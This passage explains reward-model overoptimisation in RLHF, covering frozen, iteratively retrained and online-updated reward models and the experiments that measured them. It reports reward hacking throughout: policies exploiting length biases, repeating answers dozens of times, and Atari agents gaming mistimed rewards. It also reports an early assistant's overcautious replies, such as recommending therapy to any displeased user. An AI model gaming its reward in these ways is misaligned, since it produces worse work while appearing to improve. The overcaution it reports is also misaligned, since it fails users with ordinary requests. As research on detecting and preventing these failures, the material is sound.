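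Freezing was therefore meant as one half of an alternating scheme, but each further round costs money. The summarisation labels took thousands of hours of labellers' time. In 2025 Lambert still listed the cost and complexity of collecting preference data as a main challenge, alongside the need to collect it on outputs from the model being trained. The second need adds to the cost, because that model changes with every update and the labelled outputs soon come from an old version. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) complain in *Unlocking the Critic* that scoring answers with human feedback, reward models or automatic checkers is too expensive to scale with the amount of reinforcement learning developers would like to do.

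A frozen reward model also gives the same answer the same score throughout training, an argument for freezing that neither OpenAI paper makes explicitly. Two reward models fitted at different times can have different zero points and scales. If developers swap one for the other in the middle of a run, the critic's estimates become wrong, and a rise in the average score might mean better answers or just a model that gives higher scores. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled each new reward model to a fixed mean and variance for this reason. Human judges drift too. When the same team asked for ratings from 1 to 10, the ratings shifted during training as labellers got used to the changing policy's outputs.

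### How the policy moves away from its labels

A frozen reward model becomes less accurate as a policy is trained against it, because the answers it scores change. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by training policies against one reward model, with KL penalties from strong to weak, and asking labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement while labellers' preference for the summaries fell, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with their choices.

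The errors can start small. In a separate test, labellers made minimal edits that improved a summary. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the largest policy's reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. A length bias of that size does little harm if the reward model only ranks a fixed set of summaries. But reinforcement learning also reinforces answers that score well only because of the bias, so the policy writes them more and more often.

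Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as distribution shift, a mismatch between the data used to fit a model and the data it meets in use. They show that the shift makes the estimate of the reward model's parameters inconsistent, so it would not converge to the right values however many labels from the original distribution developers added. The scores then also push the policy in the wrong direction.

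Their remedy refits the reward model on the old comparisons, without new labels, but gives more weight to those whose answers the current policy would be likely to write. For example, if the policy has started to answer in bullet points and 3% of the labelled comparisons involved bullet points, reweighting makes those comparisons count for much more. Reweighting doesn't help if the policy has started to give a kind of answer that no labeller saw.

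People also tend to choose the things they overrate, but a diner who orders a disappointing dish soon tastes it.

### The curve of rising and falling quality

Collecting enough human judgements to map this rise and fall in detail is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a *gold reward model*, whose scores they treated as the truth. This model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then trained policies against each small model using PPO with no KL penalty, and scored the policies' answers with the gold model during training.

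In every case the true score rose and then fell, and one formula described its path well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in true reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL distance between the current and starting policies. The logarithm is natural, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted, not because a theory predicted it. It cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

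With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the formula gives:

| d | KL distance (d²) | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 (the peak) |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |

A reward of 0 is the average quality of the starting policy, so at d = 28 training has erased all its earlier gains. But the frozen reward model's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would think the policy was still improving.

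The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its slope is zero. The gains are gone at d = e^(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times as far. The peak is very sensitive to β because β is in the exponent. If β falls from 0.3 to 0.25, the peak moves from d = 10.3 to d = 20.1 and the best reward rises from 3.1 to 5.0.

### Which errors sit in α and which in β

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with two kinds of error. One is noise. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus a random error that has nothing to do with quality. Picking high-scoring answers then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, in proportion to how much each varies:

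expected true gain = gain in score × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, 80% of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. More optimisation still increases true reward, so noise of this kind lowers α but can't make the curve turn down.

The downturn occurs only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the labelled examples, and β captures most of these errors. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better among the labelled examples, the reward model learns that longer is better and keeps preferring longer answers well past the point where extra length stops helping.

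The experiments fit this reading. Larger reward models had a smaller β, as expected if they handle unfamiliar answers better, while α hardly changed with size. This is still an interpretation, because nobody separated the two kinds of error directly. It matters for retraining. In the same paper, Gao and colleagues derive a version of the formula for several rounds of retraining, in which the extra rounds reduce the harm from β but do not affect α.

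The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both. Adding a KL penalty did not change the true reward at any given distance, so it only had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

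The amount of data mattered more. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

The gold model's labels are true by definition, so the experiment leaves out every case in which labellers chose an answer that only looked better.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump in methods that have no separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation, fit the policy directly to the comparisons, so the policy can't learn to exploit a reward model that gives strange answers high scores. Quality, judged by GPT-4 on summaries of Reddit posts, still rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. Policies that could move far from their starting point often did best after seeing only a quarter of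 the data. Gao's formula fitted these results, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the hump. Like a frozen reward model, these methods rely on a fixed set of labels, which suggests that the labels account for much of the limit on quality.

### How far a fixed set of labels can go

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how their constants depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance that developers allow the policy to move, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

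√min(log M, K)

In a simplified model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. The best of N random draws then beats the average by about √(2 log N) standard deviations, so each further improvement needs many more draws. Moving a policy from answering at random to giving the best of N answers takes a KL distance of about log N, so the gain available within a KL distance of K is proportional to √K. The number of labels sets a second limit on the gain, and the smaller of the two applies. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no evidence for preferring any answer outside that set. The policy can then do no better than pick the best labelled answer that suits the prompt, which limits the gain to about √(2 log M).

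With M = 100,000 comparisons, log M is about 11.5. A budget of K = 4 uses only part of what those labels could support, so collecting more would not help. Once K exceeds about 11.5, the number of labels is the limit, and further training does not help. Developers should therefore increase K in step with log M, adding about 2.3 to the budget each time they collect ten times as many labels.

By this rule, adding more labels of the same kind brings steeply diminishing returns. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 10%. Doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The limit holds no matter how developers fit the reward model, because it follows from how many answers the labels cover.

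The theory predicts that the gain levels off, but Gao's curve turns down because real reward models differ from the ideal one in the proof. The ideal model gives an average score to any answer it has no information about, so a policy has no incentive to move towards such answers. Real reward models sometimes give unfamiliar answers very high scores, which draw the policy towards those answers and make the gain fall.

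Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the best true reward that each reward model could deliver on 128 new prompts. For the smallest one, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The first two are statistically indistinguishable, so it is clear from the data that returns diminish steeply, but the exact form is less certain. The pattern held when the researchers made the labels noisy enough to flip a third of them.

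Two features of the tests limit what developers can conclude from them. The labels came from a gold model, and human labels may behave differently. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies. They picked the best of up to 8,192 answers or reweighted those answers, and both methods use very little KL distance. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-N selection for the same improvement, so a KL budget of 11.5 is not a stopping point for PPO.

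The theory also assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without knowing anything about how good the answers are. This matches a reward model trained once on the starting policy's outputs. Aouad and colleagues leave for future work the case where developers check what the policy produces as it changes and label those new outputs.

### A frozen critic that kept its ranking

Li and colleagues report the most encouraging recent result for freezing. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model, to solve maths problems using PPO and a program that checked the final answers. The critic learned from about 563,000 checked answers to estimate the probability that an attempt would be correct. The team then froze the critic, turned off the checker and continued to train Qwen3-4B with the critic's estimate as its only reward.

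The critic scored the answers that each policy wrote at successive points in training, to test whether its accuracy declined as the policy changed. At the start, the probability that it scored a correct answer above an incorrect one was about 0.96. This probability showed no significant trend over 310 steps in any run where training stayed healthy.

Ranking answers well is not enough to make a score a safe reward, though. Among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome, the critic scored longer ones lower. When the researchers used its raw score in an early run, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. They responded by estimating the effect of length and subtracting it. In the final design they also turned the corrected score into a verdict: 1 if it exceeded a cut-off and 0 otherwise. On 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, a US mathematics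 competition, the starting policy solved 21.2%, and the runs went as follows:

| Reward during training | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker's verdict | 25.0% | 21.7% | Unchanged |
| Frozen critic, yes or no (average of three runs) | 25.7% | 21.2% | 2–7% shorter |
| Frozen critic, continuous score, corrected for length | 29.2% | 16.2% | 34% longer |
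| Frozen critic, continuous score, uncorrected | 23.8% | 17.1% | 35% shorter |

The corrected continuous score did better than the checker for a while, then far worse, the same rise and fall that Gao found. Answers grew until nearly all of them hit the length limit, and by the end a typical response stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start. This was the only run in which the critic's ranking became significantly worse, falling from 0.97 to 0.93, because the policy was producing unfinished, repetitive text of a kind the critic had hardly seen.

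The yes-or-no reward avoided the decline because pushing a score further above the cut-off earned nothing. It gave up the higher peak in exchange.

The critic's cut-off did drift. At first the critic passed 0.5 to 1 percentage points more answers than the checker would have, and by step 300 the excess was about five points. In another run, where the checker supplied the reward for a random half of the answers, the excess ended at only 1.3 points.

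The study tests freezing less severely than the 310 steps suggest, because the policy had already trained against the same checker for 700 steps and had little left to learn. Averaged over four separate tests, further training with the checker raised the starting policy's score by 1.8 points, and training with the frozen critic raised it by 1.1. With gains that small, the policy may not have changed enough to expose the critic's worst errors. Mathematics is also an easier case than most tasks, because every label used to train the critic was based on whether an answer was actually right. Li and colleagues have not tried larger models or other kinds of task.

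### When freezing is good enough

A frozen reward model is safe when the policy is optimised only lightly against it. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and collecting labels online gave no further improvement. Developers who stop optimising well before the peak still get most of the available gain. In the worked example, a policy at d = 5 is less than half way to the peak but has 84% of the best reward.

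A second option is to use several frozen reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with open models and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, since human labellers often disagree at about that rate. They fitted five reward models to the same data with different random starting points, then rewarded each answer with either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among them. Models fitted to the same labels tend to give similar scores to answers like the labelled ones and different scores to unfamiliar ones, so the method lowers the reward for roughly those answers that the labels don't cover.

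With PPO, the ensemble of five reward models reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which noticeably reduced the final quality. An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share, such as a preference for length learned from the labels. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in the same year that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but do not eliminate it.

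Li and colleagues add two conditions. The reward should not favor extreme scores, and the policy's answers must continue to resemble those the evaluator was trained on. When they limited answers to 1,024 tokens, only 0.7% of attempts finished, and the evaluator overrated the attempts from the first step. The policy went from solving 5.5% of training problems under the limit to solving 19.3%, but its accuracy with room to reason fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

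All of these cases depend on someone noticing when the curve turns, and the run's own statistics may not show it. In the run that ended with 68 restatements, the critic's average score stayed close to the true success rate throughout, and the usual measure of variety in the policy's outputs hardly changed, but accuracy on separate test problems fell. For mathematics, a program can easily measure that accuracy. For helpfulness or tact, the equivalent is having people judge the current policy's answers, and Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that these judgements can go straight into the reward model's training set.

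## Retraining the reward model between rounds

Iterated RLHF retrains the reward model in rounds, using people's judgements of the current policy's answers. Each round has six steps.

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The developers combine these comparisons with those from earlier rounds.
4. They fit a new reward model, starting from the same pretrained network as before.
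5. They choose a starting point for the policy and train it against the new scores.
6. The trained policy writes the answers for the next round.

The reward model is retrained between rounds and stays frozen within each round. Many papers call this procedure "online RLHF", and Chaudhari and colleagues treat the two names as synonyms. This procedure differs from online updating, in which the reward model changes while the policy trains.

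New labels show whether people like kinds of answer that no labeller had seen before, which reweighting the old labels can't do. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their reweighting in stages as the policy changed, and their policies reached a higher reward than standard PPO without extra data. Their method can save the expense of collecting new labels while the old ones still cover what the policy writes.

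### Three choices in every round

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) identifies three points where developers have to decide how much to carry over from earlier rounds.

| Choice | Carry over nothing | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | Use only the newest | Pool all of them, or take an equal sample from every round |
| Score that trains the policy | Use only the newest reward model | Average the scores of all the reward models so far, take the lowest, or average the models' weights |
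| Policy's starting point | Restart from the imitation-trained model | Continue from the last policy, or start part of the way towards it |

Pooling labels makes each reward model slower to fit than the last. With 1,000 new comparisons per round, the fourth reward model trains on 4,000. Sampling equally from the four rounds keeps the total at 1,000, with 250 from each. Keeping the old reward models and combining their scores takes more compute during scoring, because every model must score every answer the policy writes. Averaging the models' weights avoids this by merging them into one network.

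For the policy, the intermediate option also mixes weights:

new start = (1 − η) × last round's start + η × last round's result

With η = 1, the policy continues from where it finished the previous round, and with η = 0.5, it starts halfway between that point and the imitation-trained model. Restarting from the imitation-trained model discards the computation used to train the previous policy, but it also removes any bad behavior that policy had learned.

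### What the single-run curve predicts for several rounds

Gao and colleagues used their curve for one frozen reward model, R(d) = d(α − β log d), to estimate how much retraining should help. Suppose k rounds cover a total distance d, with a fresh reward model for each stretch of d/k. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together gain

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds adds β d log k to the true reward of a single run at the same distance. In the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.3, a single run peaks at d = 10.3 with a true reward of 3.1. Splitting that distance into four rounds adds 0.3 × 10.3 × log 4, or about 4.3, for a total of 7.4.

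The peak also moves to d = k e^(α/β − 1), where the slope of the new formula is zero. With four rounds, the policy can therefore move four times as far as with one before quality starts to fall. The reward at the peak is β times that distance, so it also grows in proportion to k.

| Rounds | True reward at d = 10.3 | Distance at the peak | True reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
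| 2 | 5.2 | 20.6 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 41.2 | 12.4 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 82.5 | 24.7 |

At a fixed distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds 2.1. The gains in the last column are large because the policy is also allowed to move further.

The added term contains β but not α, so in this model retraining does not reduce noise in the labels. If labellers pick at random on one pair in five, they will probably still do so in the fourth round.

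One of the formula's two assumptions is that α and β stay the same in every round, so that a policy that has already improved three times gains as much from the next stretch as the original did from the first. There is evidence against this. In the same paper, the larger policy started out better and gained less from training. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also tested a reward model trained on labels from every stage of their project. It predicted 74% of people's choices between answers from the initial model, 70% between answers that a reward model had already picked as the best of several, and 67% between answers from RLHF-trained policies. Better answers are harder to tell apart, so later reward models may well be less accurate even with fresh labels.

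The other assumption is that distances add up. Since d is the square root of the KL distance, it behaves roughly like a length. Two rounds of length 5 move the policy a distance of 10 if the second continues in the same direction as the first, but only about 7 if it turns at a right angle. Gao and colleagues based the assumption on how KL distance grew within their single runs and left experiments with several rounds to future work.

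The formula must also fail when rounds become very short. The reward it predicts at any distance grows without limit as k increases, because the single-run curve has an infinite slope at its starting point. Gao and colleagues expect a maximum useful number of rounds but could not say what it is.

### A simulation of four rounds

Wolf and colleagues ran the first systematic study of overoptimisation across rounds. They used AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for simulating RLHF, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. The policy had about 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran four rounds for each configuration, usually with eight random seeds, and measured true reward on 2,000 held-out instructions.

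In the first round, true reward collapsed below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. When the policy restarted each round, true reward stayed positive at these distances by the fourth round, however the researchers combined the labels.

This improvement could have come from more labels or from labels on more relevant answers. The runs that used only the newest labels had 1,000 comparisons in round four, the same number as in round one, and still avoided the collapse. So at least part of the benefit came from labelling an optimised policy's answers.

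More labels helped too. Pooling every round's comparisons gave the highest true reward, especially at KL distances between 50 and 200, and it was already ahead in round two. An equal sample from all rounds did slightly better than the newest labels alone. Pooling may have helped more here than it would in a big laboratory, because 1,000 comparisons is fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found reward models needed before they began to do much better than chance.

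Combining old reward models did not match pooling. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging scores or weights worked about as well as using the newest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked considerably better and came close to pooling by round four.

The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every set-up. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distribution of the reward model's scores with the gold model's, and in every round the two grew further apart once the policy had moved far from its starting point. Average scores don't show all of this mismatch, which matters because training pushes the policy towards whichever answers score highest.

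A term in log k would produce flattening, since going from one round to two adds 0.69 to log k, the third round adds 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. But this is weak support for the formula, because many other curves flatten too. The formula also assumes that each round begins where the last one ended, whereas the best set-up restarted the policy from the imitation-trained model each time and covered the whole distance again with a better reward model. The study therefore supports the general idea that fresh labels reduce overoptimisation, but does not test whether distances add together across rounds.

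### Restarting the policy or continuing

The runs that continued from the previous policy were closer to the situation in the formula, and they did worst. Their policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four. When the researchers sampled labels in the same way but restarted the policy, results improved every round, so the starting point caused the difference.

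Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too uniform to give reinforcement learning much to compare. Starting part of the way back produced steady improvement on average, particularly with the larger reward model, but it did not fix the most overoptimised runs.

This result is consistent with the formula, which predicts gains only if each round stops early enough. In the worked example, a round longer than d = 28 loses more than it gains, so a series of such rounds would get steadily worse. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the same 6,000 steps and recommend early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart.

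There is a theoretical argument for continuing. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary policy training can make optimal answers exponentially rare even while the average reward rises, because the policy concentrates on answers that are good but not the best. Training then stalls, since the policy hardly ever produces the answers it needs to learn from. A KL penalty that ties the policy to its original model doesn't prevent this loss of coverage, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy improve is also weak enough to let coverage collapse.

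They solve this by applying a strong penalty but measuring it from the most recent policy, moving the reference point forward at intervals. Each stretch of training then makes a small, safe improvement, and these improvements add up.

The two studies reach different conclusions about where to begin each round because they treat reward errors differently. Huang and colleagues assume that the reward is correct, so their policy has no errors to exploit and gains nothing from restarting. In the simulation, the reward models were wrong, and restarting removed whatever the policy had learned from their errors. The simulation also used a very weak KL penalty, so it did not test the short, tightly constrained stretches of training that the theory recommends. Together, the studies suggest that continuing is reasonable after a short round that ended before the peak, and that restarting is safer when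 it is unclear whether the round ended before the peak.

### Retraining that fails to correct an error

New labels don't always fix the reward model. In iterated RLHF, the policy's answers determine what the reward model learns from next, and *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses how this loop can go wrong. A policy that has found a blind spot in the reward model fills the next training set with answers that exploit it. A reward model with enough capacity can learn that these answers are poor, but one too simple to represent what people want may have the same errors reinforced.

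They showed this in a simulation with a known best answer. Under standard retraining, the policy first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away from it. In further tests, this drift happened most often when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger reward model could improve the outcome substantially.

Their remedy adjusts the policy's reward using the last two versions of the reward model. In the simplest form, if the newest version scores an answer at 2.0 and the previous one scored it at 2.6, the earlier model probably overrated answers of that kind, so the method lowers the reward further, in proportion to the 0.6 drop. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, a separate language model compared answers to 817 questions. The adjusted policy won 242 comparisons and the ordinary one won 201, with 374 ties. A version with access to the simulated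 human's true preferences won by 440 to 256, but developers don't have that information in practice. The researchers trained only the last layer of the reward model, which is close to the low-capacity case they warn about in their theory, so the advantage may be smaller with a full-sized reward model.

A different problem arises when both answers in a comparison share a flaw. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports experiments in which the original labels favoured an unwanted trait. Training quickly amplified the trait until almost every answer from the best policy had it. In most new comparisons collected from that policy, both answers had the trait, so the choice between them contained no information about it. Adding these pairs to the old ones diluted the original bias, and later rounds suppressed the trait, but the policy's gains in overall quality also shrank.

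The new pairs helped by accident in this case, because they weakened a wrong lesson. If people had disliked the trait, pairs in which both answers had it would have been just as uninformative. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) similarly criticizes standard rounds for relying on the policy's own randomness to produce varied answers. Developers can get more variety by taking the two answers from different models, as two of the best-documented industrial projects did.

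### How companies have run the rounds

About once a week for five weeks, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated the models that their crowdworkers talked to. Each round, they mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones and trained new reward models and new policies. They were concerned that RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, so they gave crowdworkers several versions at once, from different rounds and stages of training.

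The rounds added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 44,000 from the initial model and the 52,000 from a system that picked the best of several answers, usually 16. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy to one trained without the new data. To check whether the improvement came only from having more data, the team trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy that used equal shares from all three sources to the one that used only comparisons from the initial model.

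This is better evidence than a simulation because real people judged the answers. But a third of the mixed dataset came from the best-of-several system, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds. The team also thought that the quality of its crowdworkers had probably improved during the project. The labels were noisy too, with researchers and crowdworkers agreeing on only about 63% of comparisons.

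Meta worked on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than 1.4 million comparisons, collected in weekly batches, and five versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Labellers wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two different model variants. Meta's researchers collected new labels on the latest models before each version because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. Each version started again from the base model, a choice that later proved most robust in simulation. The researchers trained the first few versions only on the best answers from the version before. After RLHF-V3 became worse at rhyming, they brought back top answers from all earlier versions.

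More recent public evidence is thinner and less consistent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says companies rarely run the RLHF pipeline only once and keep updating reward models, preference data and safety policies. It does not name a company or give a number of rounds. Gauthier and colleagues also write that leading systems have moved to iterated RLHF, but the four reports they cite date from 2022 and 2023. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) aimed to provide an open recipe because the data and training details behind the Claude and Llama 2 results were not fully public.

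Some developers collect no new human comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, takes its rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that anyone can download. The policy still learns from scores on its own latest answers, but the scores come from a model that other people trained on answers from other systems. This avoids the cost that Chaudhari and colleagues give as the main drawback of iterated RLHF, but no one corrects the reward model when the policy's answers expose a weakness in it.

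The public record therefore shows that companies have used rounds successfully, but not how many rounds the leading laboratories run today or how they decide when to stop.

### Noticing that another round is due

In Byrnes's model of the brain, a bite of bread corrects the digestive predictor as soon as it arrives. Nothing in a training run triggers a correction this way. Anthropic and Meta collected labels every week, whether or not the reward model had become inaccurate. A team that wants to time corrections by the policy's progress instead needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the reward model.

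The cheapest way to detect a policy exploiting its reward model uses labels the team already has. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained policies against only one of the two. Early in training, the two models gave the policy similar scores. Later, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, and the gap widened. This gap shows that the policy has begun to exploit features specific to the model it was trained against. The gap probably understates the problem because the two models can share errors, as models in an ensemble can.

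Meta looked for a similar gap using a more general reward model that it had trained on various public datasets. Its researchers found none and suggested that the regular rounds might be the reason. A second model trained on different data is less likely to share the first one's errors, but it may also be less accurate on the answers being scored.

*Rufus-Air* tracked answer length and reward model scores on a separate set of prompts every five steps. These scores aren't enough on their own to detect overoptimisation, because an overoptimised policy also scores highly on new prompts.

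Another warning sign is that the policy's scores lie near the top of the range in the labelled data, where the reward model has seen few examples. Bai and colleagues noticed this in an early version of their assistant, whose scores on harmful requests had reached that upper range while its helpfulness scores were still normal. The assistant had learned to give exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The reward model had seen many bad replies to harmful requests but few good ones.

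The most direct test is to ask people. *Llama 2* describes a way to do this at no extra cost, by having labellers in each new batch compare answers from the old and new versions of the policy. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the reward model's scores into a predicted preference rate, which the team can check against the labellers' choices. If the new policy scores one point higher on average, labellers should prefer it about 73% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, the true gap is about 0.4 points, less than half what the reward model predicted. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred the later policies, but by less than the scores implied.

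A team can also test the current reward model on the newest labels before training on them. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing. At that sample size, an accuracy of 67% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a drop of one or two points could easily be chance. A larger drop can come from harder comparisons rather than an outdated reward model. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with labellers on 81% of the pairs they judged significantly different in quality but on only 55% of those they judged nearly equal. As policies improve, more pairs are close in quality, so any reward model's measured accuracy will fall.

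It is fairer to compare the old reward model with one refitted with the new labels, testing both on the same held-back pairs. If the refitted model is clearly better, the old one was out of date, and training the policy against the refitted one is likely to help. If the two perform equally well, another round will probably gain little.

Ideally, retraining would end with a *performatively stable* reward model, one that stays the same when developers retrain it on answers from a policy optimised against it. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach one. Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally doesn't meet those conditions, since a small change in the reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy. A team therefore can't assume that its rounds will converge, and an evaluator that passed the test after one round may fail it after the next.

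## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

Online updating corrects the reward model during a training run instead of between rounds. Of the methods AI developers use, it is the closest to how the brain corrects its predictors throughout life. Researchers first made it work on a large scale with video games and simulated robots. These tasks have a true score, which researchers can hide from the agent and use to check the result.

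### Three processes at once

Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks without showing them the score, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Three processes ran in parallel.

1. The agent acted, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. The system took pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour, and a person picked the clip in which better things happened.
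3. Supervised learning fitted the reward model to these choices. A clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards over its frames, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned the gap between two clips into a probability.

The processes ran at the same time, so the human judges kept receiving new clips and the agent kept receiving the latest version of the reward model. Judges spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips and saw less than 1% of the agents' behavior. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, the Atari agents learned a good deal in most games but matched agents trained on the true reward in only some.

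The requests for labels became rarer as training went on. For Atari, the researchers collected 500 comparisons from an agent that played at random, and then lowered the rate roughly in proportion to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of frames played so far. The rate halves after 5 million frames and falls to a tenth after 45 million. The early labels gave the reward model a reasonable start, and the later ones let it adapt as the agent reached situations that a beginner never sees. The system trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old ones would not swamp the new.

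This schedule depends on how long training has run, not on how wrong the reward model is. An Atari agent that finds a new trick after 45 million frames gets labels at a tenth of the original rate, whereas a person who takes up golf at 60 still finds out after every shout whether a blow follows, just as a child would. The contractors also labelled at uneven rates, which may have concentrated their labels on narrow parts of a game.

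A changing reward is also harder to learn from. Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that had worked with changing rewards, and gave the robots a bonus for varied behaviour to keep them exploring. They trained the Atari reward model before the agent started learning, because an agent that follows an untrained reward model may learn a bad policy that it can't unlearn.

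### What happened when the labels stopped

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. To rule out human error, they had a program supply the labels, always preferring the clip with the higher true score. In one test, they gathered all the labels at the start of training, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Endless volleys are optimal under a reward model that has learned only that losing a point is bad.

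The researchers thought this happened because the agent met different situations as it improved, so a reward model fitted to early play captured only part of the true reward. But this was a severe test of freezing the reward model, because the model never received a label on skilled play.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested a frozen reward model under more favourable conditions. Their agents learned nine Atari games, starting by imitating an expert's play. Training then ran for 500 iterations of 100,000 steps each. The reward model stayed fixed during each iteration, after which the system collected labels for randomly chosen clips and trained it further. This is iterated RLHF with very short rounds. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and the rest at a falling rate, from about 53 in the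 first iteration to about 5 in the last. Most runs again used labels generated from the game score.

The team then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent. This reward model had already learned from labels on a whole run, including the skilled play at the end, so the new agent's task should have been easier. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained with continuing labels, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the reward from the model kept rising while the agent's game score collapsed, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models.

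Timing errors explain some of these loopholes. The reward models usually agreed well with the game score over 1,000 steps but less well over 25. If a reward model gives credit slightly before the points arrive, for example, an agent can earn more reward by staying just short of scoring than by scoring.

With continuing labels, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent *reward hacking* (raising the reward by exploiting its flaws) only when the feedback was frozen. Once an exploit is common in the agent's play, it appears in the labelled clips, and the new labels lower its predicted reward. A rare exploit can last longer. At five comparisons per iteration, a behaviour that fills 1% of the agent's play would appear in a labelled clip about once every million steps. Choosing clips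 more cleverly might shorten the delay, though when the team picked clips on which several reward models disagreed, the results were no better than with random choice.

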